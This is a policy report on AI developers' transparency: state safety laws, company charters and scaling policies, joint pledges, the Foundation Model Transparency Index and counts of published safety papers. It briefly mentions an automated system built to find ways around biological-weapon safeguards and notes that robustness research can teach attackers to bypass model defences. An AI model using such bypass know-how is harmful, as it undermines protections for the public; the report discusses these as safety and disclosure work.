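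Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks on developers. Its law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out this requirement as going beyond California and New York. The auditor would see material that the public does not. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and a developer could comply with a weak framework without being safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the audit duty from 1 January 2028, so there will be no results to judge for some time. Only California's law could have led to a penalty by December 2026, and none had become public by then.

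Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, since no major developer will stay out of all three states. Congress could override these laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law by early December. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 cannot repeal state AI laws, but it told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

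Under the House draft, developers would still have to disclose catastrophic risks, but to federal rather than state standards. It is less certain whether they would still have to disclose information about their training data. If choosing what to train on counts as developing a model, the draft would suspend AB 2013 for three years, even if xAI loses its challenge to the law.

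## What developers' charters and policies promise

California, New York and Illinois now require safety frameworks, which some developers had already begun to publish voluntarily. GovAI credits Anthropic with the first, in September 2023, and says eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. A voluntary promise can cover things that no law mentions, such as research papers, but the company can reword or drop it. Its value depends on what the company promises to publish, how firmly it commits, what exceptions it keeps, and who checks that it complies.

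### What wording can show

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and the next version of the policy allowed six months so that staff would not have to rush. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", nobody could have shown that the company was three days late. Outsiders have reason to want precise wording because it lets them check whether a developer has kept its promise, which also gives developers a reason to avoid it.

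Comparing versions of a charter or policy shows what a company has stopped promising, but not what it does. A company that deletes a pledge to publish research may go on publishing it, since developers sometimes publish more than they have promised. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) introduced a duty to disclose each redaction in a risk report, and according to its changelog, the previous report had already met that standard.

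### OpenAI's two statements of principle

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The last of its four principles, "Cooperative orientation", covers publishing. It commits OpenAI to "providing public goods" that help society on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said that at the time this included "publishing most of our AI research". It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, but to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

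OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to providing public goods. Publishing most of its research was an example of what that meant at the time, and OpenAI expected to publish less later. It could therefore stop publishing most of its research without breaking the Charter. However, the only reasons it gave for publishing less were safety and security, so it could not cite the Charter to justify withholding a paper to stop rivals from copying a product.

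OpenAI made a firmer promise about safety research under another principle of its Charter, "Long-term safety", committing itself to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". This requires sharing the research, since other companies cannot adopt a safety method they don't know about. But the Charter sets no deadline and names nobody to check compliance, and OpenAI could arguably keep this promise by briefing other laboratories in private.

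OpenAI published a second statement, written by its chief executive, on 26 April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of the five includes a pledge to publish research. Altman writes that OpenAI must continue to do "great work on technical alignment", which is research on making AI systems act as people intend, but does not mention sharing it. He also accepts that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", but does not commit it to supplying any information for that purpose. His only promise of transparency is that OpenAI will be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

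Altman does not mention the Charter, which OpenAI left on its website. Both documents give OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a reader could take them to apply together, in which case the Charter's sentences about publishing still apply, or could take the new principles as a replacement. The documents also differ on how to treat competitors. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. heise's comparison, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, found that the company's focus had moved towards social and economic issues.

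The 2026 principles are probably the better guide to what OpenAI now intends, because they are newer and Altman says they guide its work. But if they have replaced the Charter, OpenAI owes the public an explanation under its new promise. Altman gives only a general one, that the company is a much larger force than it was a few years ago and must be ready to update its positions. If both documents are in force, OpenAI could have said so in a sentence. Because the Charter's status is unclear, anyone who accuses OpenAI of breaking its promise on safety research must first argue that the promise still applies.

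### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's AI Principles of June 2018 had seven objectives. One committed Google to designing systems that gave people relevant explanations and a way to appeal. Another committed it to sharing knowledge by publishing educational materials, best practices and research. In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad headings and dropped the promise of explanations. News coverage concentrated on its deletion of a list of uses it had ruled out, including weapons. Google now undertakes to invest in safety research and share what it learns with others in the field. This commitment is specific to safety research, which the 2018 wording was not, but it is vaguer about form, since a company can share what it learns in a blog post or a private meeting.

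Google DeepMind has a separate Frontier Safety Framework that defines levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous. Under the February 2025 version, if a model reaches such a level and poses a serious risk that safeguards do not cover, Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. It may give them test results, but the framework includes no commitment to share this information with the public.

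Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, is mostly about when a model would be too dangerous to release or keep developing. Meta's main form of openness at the time was releasing its models, which it intended to keep doing. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but they can't learn from the weights what tests Meta ran or what data it used.

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI lists kinds of information, such as test results, that it "may" publish but does not promise to. It also reserves the right to redact this information for reasons of public safety, national security and intellectual property. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and a report with each new frontier model, regardless of their own policies.

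### Joint pledges

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily committed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every significant new model. Each report would cover the model's safety tests, limitations and risks to society, but would include tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as it was responsible to disclose them. The pledge applied to models more powerful than the best ones then available, and it did not provide for an outside body to check the reports.

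In May 2024 sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, which helps explain the dates of Google's and Meta's frameworks. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the other commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They agreed to share withheld details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Anthropic later used a very similar test to justify redactions in its pilot risk report.

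The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed in November 2026. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines, so outsiders will find it harder to check than the Seoul promise, which had a deadline.

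### Anthropic's policies

In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress in that area. It treated safety research differently because other developers could use it to make their own models safer. The distinction can be hard to apply. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product.

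Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns catastrophic risks rather than research papers. Its early versions consisted largely of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

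Anthropic dropped that description in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it cannot commit to following all of those recommendations unless others do. The new version also introduced risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic (2026) calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and archives the original wording of each. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, by building an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons.

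Anthropic's firmest promise in the policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, than any model it has analysed publicly. Outsiders would otherwise learn little about such a model, because most disclosure promises apply only once a model is released.

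Other parts of the policy are less firm. Anthropic will "aim to minimize" redactions. The policy lists four reasons for redacting text, such as intellectual property and public safety, but the list is open-ended ("include but are not limited to"). Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, but it only aims to justify each one, often in very general terms.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could pause development even where the policy did not require it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for novel weapons and the rules for analysing individual models between reports. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to notify the public of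 each redaction but reduced access inside the company. Anthropic must now show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all regular-clearance staff were entitled to see it. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists no later version.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a risk report if the Trust requests one, although that review may be private. Without such a request, review is mandatory only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out material that readers need to meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust can make this finding, but outsiders cannot. Employees who have seen the full text can raise concerns.

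A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Models reach the threshold if they become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also reach it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling is a steep requirement because it means fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if developers triple the computing power they use in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years in one would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

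In November 2026 Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, concludes with some uncertainty that this model has not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

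But this makes it unclear whether outside review is now mandatory, because the definition of "highly capable" refers to a model that has crossed the threshold. If the next risk report covers no such model, Anthropic could argue that review remains optional unless the Trust requests it. Anthropic has already allowed outside reviews that were not required, including the one described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by July. Another passage seems to promise more, because it lists risk reports "subject to external review" among Anthropic's plans for the automated research threshold and does not mention redaction. According to a footnote, however, this list only summarises commitments from other parts of the policy.

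In a mandatory review, the reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can have no close personal relationships with Anthropic staff. Anthropic must share every section of the report, though it may divide the sections among several reviewers, and it may remove only what the law or its legal rights require. It asks for comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable and whether any redaction bears on a point where they disagree with Anthropic. They are free to criticise as long as they do not publish confidential information.

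Anthropic also promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. The company can amend the policy if the board approves after consulting the Trust, but it must list the changes and publish the new version by the date it takes effect.

| Text | What is to be published | How binding | Exceptions | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | "Public goods", which then included most research | Committed to public goods; publishing is an example | Safety and security | None named |
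| OpenAI, *Our principles* (2026) | Changes to the principles | Will | None stated | None named |
| Google, AI Principles (2025) | Lessons from safety research | General undertaking | None stated | None named |
| Google DeepMind, framework (2025) | Nothing specific to the public; warnings to governments | Aims to | Confidential or sensitive information | None required |
| Meta, framework (2025) | Models | Intends to | Models that are too dangerous | None required |
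| xAI, framework (2025) | Test results and other information | May | Public safety, national security, intellectual property | None required |
| White House pledge (2023) | A report on each significant new model | Commit to | Dangerous details | None required |
| Seoul pledge (2024) | A safety framework and how the company carries it out | Commit to | Added risk; disproportionate commercial harm | Details to trusted bodies, as appropriate |
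| Paris Call (2026) | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Promised, with no deadline | Testing only "where appropriate" | Outside testing, where appropriate |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (2026) | A risk report every three to six months, with notice of each redaction | Will | Four stated grounds, and others | Mandatory if the Trust requests it, or for a significantly redacted report on a highly capable model |

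### Transparency as a supporting commitment

Transparency in these texts can be read as a supporting commitment, a promise that serves another goal and gives way when the two conflict. A hospital might publish its security failures to help other hospitals avoid them, but withhold one it has not yet fixed. The two decisions would be consistent because both serve security.

Several developers combined promises to publish with limits on what they would publish. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to publish research that would help society prepare for AGI, but expected to publish less where publishing became dangerous. Early on, Anthropic refused to publish capabilities research for the same reason it published safety research. At the White House, companies promised to report on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that they could do so responsibly.

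The exceptions for commercial information are harder to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic and xAI can withhold material to protect intellectual property, and the signatories at Seoul can do so to protect commercial secrets, without showing that secrecy makes anyone safer. Transparency then gives way to the company's own interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a company can do far more to raise the industry's standards if it is at the frontier. If that is right, a secret that keeps Anthropic ahead also helps safety. But a company could use this argument to defend almost any redaction, so someone outside the company needs to judge whether a particular secret is worth keeping.

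Not every promise of transparency gives way to other interests. Anthropic must give notice of each redaction, whatever the reason for it, and OpenAI's promise to be open about changes to its principles has no stated exception. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's reports must weigh the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, which suggests that the public has a claim to the information in its own right. "Supporting commitment" therefore fairly describes how most companies treat the content of their disclosures, but not Anthropic's duty to tell readers that something is missing.

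### Reporting in place of a promise to pause

Anthropic's 2026 policy also supports a different view, that reporting now serves a purpose the promise to pause once served. The earlier policy stated in advance what would happen if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, while the new one requires Anthropic to explain what it decided. In a risk report, Anthropic must justify the decision to go ahead and address whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and argues that its own models add little to it, the report must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must approve the report if that argument is a major factor in the decision.

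Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also could not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might not be able to put the safeguards for the most capable models in place, since a RAND report had concluded that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

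GovAI describes a further argument, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Removing these automatic consequences makes it easier to report danger truthfully, but it also weakens the report's effect. GovAI notes that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risk seriously, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while still defending the model's release will not provoke the same reaction.

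The GovAI analysis says its two writers were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about its constraints to a promise it would not keep. The promise had also been conditional from the start. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The writers think the risk reports help make up for the lost commitment, particularly because they cover internal models and explain the company's decisions. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". They also worry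 that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added reporting.

Critics object to the broken promise itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, listed the loss of the promise to slow down or stop among complaints about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting SB 53.

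Better reports cannot repair the harm to people who relied on the promise. Readers who now know that Anthropic will revise a central commitment also have reason to trust its other commitments less. Publishing the change and its reasons at least lets them adjust, which they could not do if the company had kept the wording and quietly planned to use the exception.

Anthropic still commits to some restraint as well as to reporting. It kept its existing safeguards, and it promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a good case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information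 to know whether either situation applies. Much of that information would have to come from its rivals, so these promises depend on how much other companies disclose.

The same division appears in Anthropic's more recent plans. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's stock market listing documents that it would accept these evaluators whatever its competitors did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

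## Audits of what developers disclose

Outsiders can also count what developers have made public rather than rely on what they promise. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this for companies that build foundation models (general-purpose models). Researchers at Stanford and other universities published its three editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

### How the index works

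The researchers score each company on its flagship model, giving one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators the company meets. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 concern its use, including the rules for customers and the reporting of security incidents.

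A company earns a point on one indicator, "data size", if it discloses how much data it used to build its model, whatever the amount. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, earned the point by reporting a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. In 2025 it did not earn the point because it gave no figure for its newer model.

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked companies to write reports that address every indicator. A company can include facts it has never published, because the researchers publish the report. Two researchers score each answer separately and discuss any disagreement. They then send the scores to the company, which can correct its answers, add information or dispute the result. In 2025 companies revised their answers on about 19 indicators each, and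 their scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

In 2025, 7 of the 23 companies contacted agreed to write reports, down from 14 of 19 the year before. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers wrote reports for six companies that had not written their own, including Anthropic and xAI, using their own searches and those of an AI agent. The agent found material the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but they had to check its findings because some were irrelevant.

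### The scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, which some summaries round down to 40. These are the scores of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, with their earlier scores where they had any:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
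| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

Wan and colleagues also give scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but the average they report matches only the scores in the table.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. In July 2026 the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Wan and colleagues' journal article is dated 2026 but reports the same edition.

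Training data was the weakest area in 2025. Companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the data's size, languages and subject matter and for letting outsiders examine or reproduce it. Eight companies earned none. Companies earned 26% of the points for computing power. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power their final training run took, and the companies whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. Scores were also low for usage data (25%) and for information about who uses the models and in which products (29%).

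The index also shows gaps in the information that companies publish most readily. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how many of the test questions were also in its model's training data, which matters because a model can do well on questions it was trained on. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

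### Whether companies became less transparent

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition of the index, in which the average score was 17 points lower than in 2024. The fall reflects changes in the index as well as in companies' behaviour, so it is weaker evidence for the title's claim than it seems.

Much of the fall in the average score between 2024 and 2025 comes from a change in which companies were included. The five that appeared only in 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers in 2025 averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. Within that group, IBM's and Writer's scores rose sharply, while the other seven fell by an average of about 15 points.

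AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have appeared in every edition. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025, when all six lost points. Meta and OpenAI fell from being the most transparent of the six in 2023 to the least transparent in 2025.

The 2024 peak also depended on companies' cooperation. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that information first released through the index added 14 points to the average, about two thirds of that year's rise. This information did become public, but a company that releases facts because a researcher asks may stop when it no longer wants to take part. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, did not write their own reports in 2025.

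In 2025, reports that companies wrote themselves averaged 54 points, and those the researchers wrote averaged 25. Some of this difference arises because outsiders cannot find unpublished facts. To test whether the companies that did not write reports were also more secretive, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable model weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of these points on average, and the others earned 3.5. The companies that did not write reports were therefore less open, but by a smaller margin than their total scores suggest.

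The indicators also changed. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and only 9 were unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier to meet. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and if another firm holds the missing information, they can get the point by saying which firm has it. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports by the 2025 standard, so the net effect is unknown.

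The best evidence of real decline is therefore the information that companies stopped giving in answer to the same question. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips it used for Llama 2 but only the type for Llama 4, and it published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral lost a point because its flagship model no longer had public weights, a change in what it released rather than in what it said. These examples show that some companies withdrew information, but not that transparency across the whole industry fell by anything like 17 points.

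### Who discloses more

The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points in 2025. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so has more use for details of its data and testing. In 2024 some companies told the researchers they had taken part because customers asked about their transparency, and others said they disclosed more to customers than to the public. These findings fit the economic argument that developers disclose when customers notice silence and hold it against them. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

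Companies told the researchers that they withheld some information because they feared lawsuits over training data or the loss of trade secrets. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. In other cases, companies said they did not have the information, or needed approval from lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to release it. An index can do little to ease companies' fears about disclosure, but it may help employees get approval by giving them a definite list of things to ask for.

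Releasing a model's weights is a separate decision from disclosing how the company made it. The five companies with open weights averaged 50 points in 2025, compared with 35 for the other eight. IBM and AI21 account for the whole difference, since the other three companies with open weights (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged 30. The company Writer scored 72 with closed weights.

Mozilla reported in 2026 that none of 16 notable open releases supplied the full data recipe, which someone would need to rebuild the training data and check what was in it. IBM got every point for training data in the 2025 index, including one for describing the data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, so full disclosure is evidently possible for some models.

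### Other audits

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling much more capable systems. No company did better than C+ overall in the December 2025 edition. The panel judges how good a company's safety practices are, which the transparency index does not measure. However, experts may reasonably disagree about a grade, and they still depend heavily on public documents and the companies' own survey answers.

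Studies of model cards cover a far larger range of developers. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), an analysis of many cards found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten cards and three earlier studies of cards with 26 sets of ethical guidelines. Developers concentrated on what their models could do and how reliably, and neglected explainability, users' autonomy and fairness, even though fairness results are central to the model card format.

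Even a complete card can go out of date. *AI Transparency Atlas* reports that companies rarely update their documents after major changes to a model. A hospital relying on a card might therefore be reading about an earlier version. The paper also reports that the information is scattered across cards, websites and blog posts. *Blueprints of Trust* found that few system cards record failures after release, and that most cover only the model, leaving out safeguards around it such as access controls and limits on use.

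Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations for evidence about what happens after models are released. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, also found that developers increasingly share information privately. An audit of public documents could therefore record a decline in public disclosure while regulators or customers were learning more.

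Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. The shared format makes companies easier to compare, but nobody scores the reports, and each company decides how much detail to give. If a company does not mention a safeguard, readers cannot tell whether it lacks the safeguard or left it out.

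### Objections to counting disclosures

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) raises several objections to its own approach. In one example, a company that pays the people who prepare its data one cent an hour would get the point for wages if it published the figure, while a company that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. The paper replies that the index does not measure responsibility, and that nobody can challenge the low wage until it is public. The reply is sound, but it means that a rising score does not by itself show that a company is behaving better.

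An index can also reward paperwork. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on the effort a company puts in, and IBM's answers closely followed the sample answers in the reporting template. Under the rule on information held by others, a company can even get a point for explaining that it doesn't know something. The company Writer earned every point for usage data, although it stated that it lacked information from the businesses that deploy its models. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Knowing who holds the figures is useful, but a reader who saw only the score would think they were public.

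Yes-or-no scoring also discards detail. In 2024 AI21 listed the exact numbers of two kinds of chip it had used. In 2025 it wrote only that it had used about 1,500 processors of three kinds, but its score did not change. The researchers address this problem by splitting complicated questions into several indicators and publishing the full reports so that others can see the details the scores leave out.

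A more serious objection is that the index does not establish whether disclosures are true. An answer must be specific enough to get a point, so a false figure for carbon emissions would score the same as a true one unless somebody spotted it. Bommasani and colleagues encourage researchers and journalists to investigate the published reports, but outsiders cannot check most figures about data or computing power. Disclosures under the 2025 indicators that require code and prompts are easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

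The researchers' independence is also open to question, because the Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM came first in 2025. The researchers disclose the partnerships and state that they did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this claim, because IBM's answers and the scoring rules are public.

Wan and colleagues can defend the exercise by pointing to changes it has produced. An earlier audit found that 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protected their model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, some because the researchers had asked.

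The total score is a poor guide for readers interested mainly in safety. Writer scored twice as many points overall as OpenAI, largely because it disclosed far more about data, computing power and usage. But OpenAI earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% of the points for disclosing safeguards built into the model, while Writer earned 40% in each category. Neither the totals nor the category scores measure which company's model is safer.

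## What laboratories have published and withheld

OpenAI wrote in its Charter in April 2018 that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Ten months later, it limited the release of its language model GPT-2 because of such concerns.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on how GPT-2 worked and how well it performed, but released only the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.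 OpenAI released its own full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The lack of misuse does not settle whether OpenAI was right to wait, because the model may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Either way, OpenAI had announced what it was withholding, given a reason that outsiders could dispute, and revisited the decision every few months. The graduates' copy also showed that secrecy had limits, since outsiders with modest resources caught up six months after the method became public.

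OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test results and a long account of the model's dangers, but omitted the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to become more important.

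OpenAI's Charter cites safety, but not competition, as a reason to publish less. OpenAI did keep to the Charter's distinction between kinds of research, since it continued to publish about GPT-4's risks but no longer explained how it had built the model. But outside safety researchers also need some details of how a model was built, for instance to check whether its training data included the questions in a safety test.

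### Counting safety papers

If laboratories treat safety research differently, it should show in what they publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for titles containing certain terms. A paper counted if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best:

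| Area of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Misbehaving models built for study | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
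| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The largest category is also the most useful for the companies' products. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, and Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. Counts like these can also easily miss papers. A coding error left some relevant papers out of the first version of the study, and the study would miss a paper by an academic with a co-author at OpenAI unless OpenAI's website linked to it.

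A more basic problem with counting papers is that companies have more reason to publish some kinds of research than others. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, whereas some robustness research would teach attackers how to get around a model's defences. If the three companies had finished 20 projects in each area and published 19 on interpretability and 10 on robustness, the counts would match those in the table, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the companies did twice as much work on interpretability. The zeros are uncertain for the same reason. They mean that the search found no papers, and a company could have been working on control for years without publishing any.

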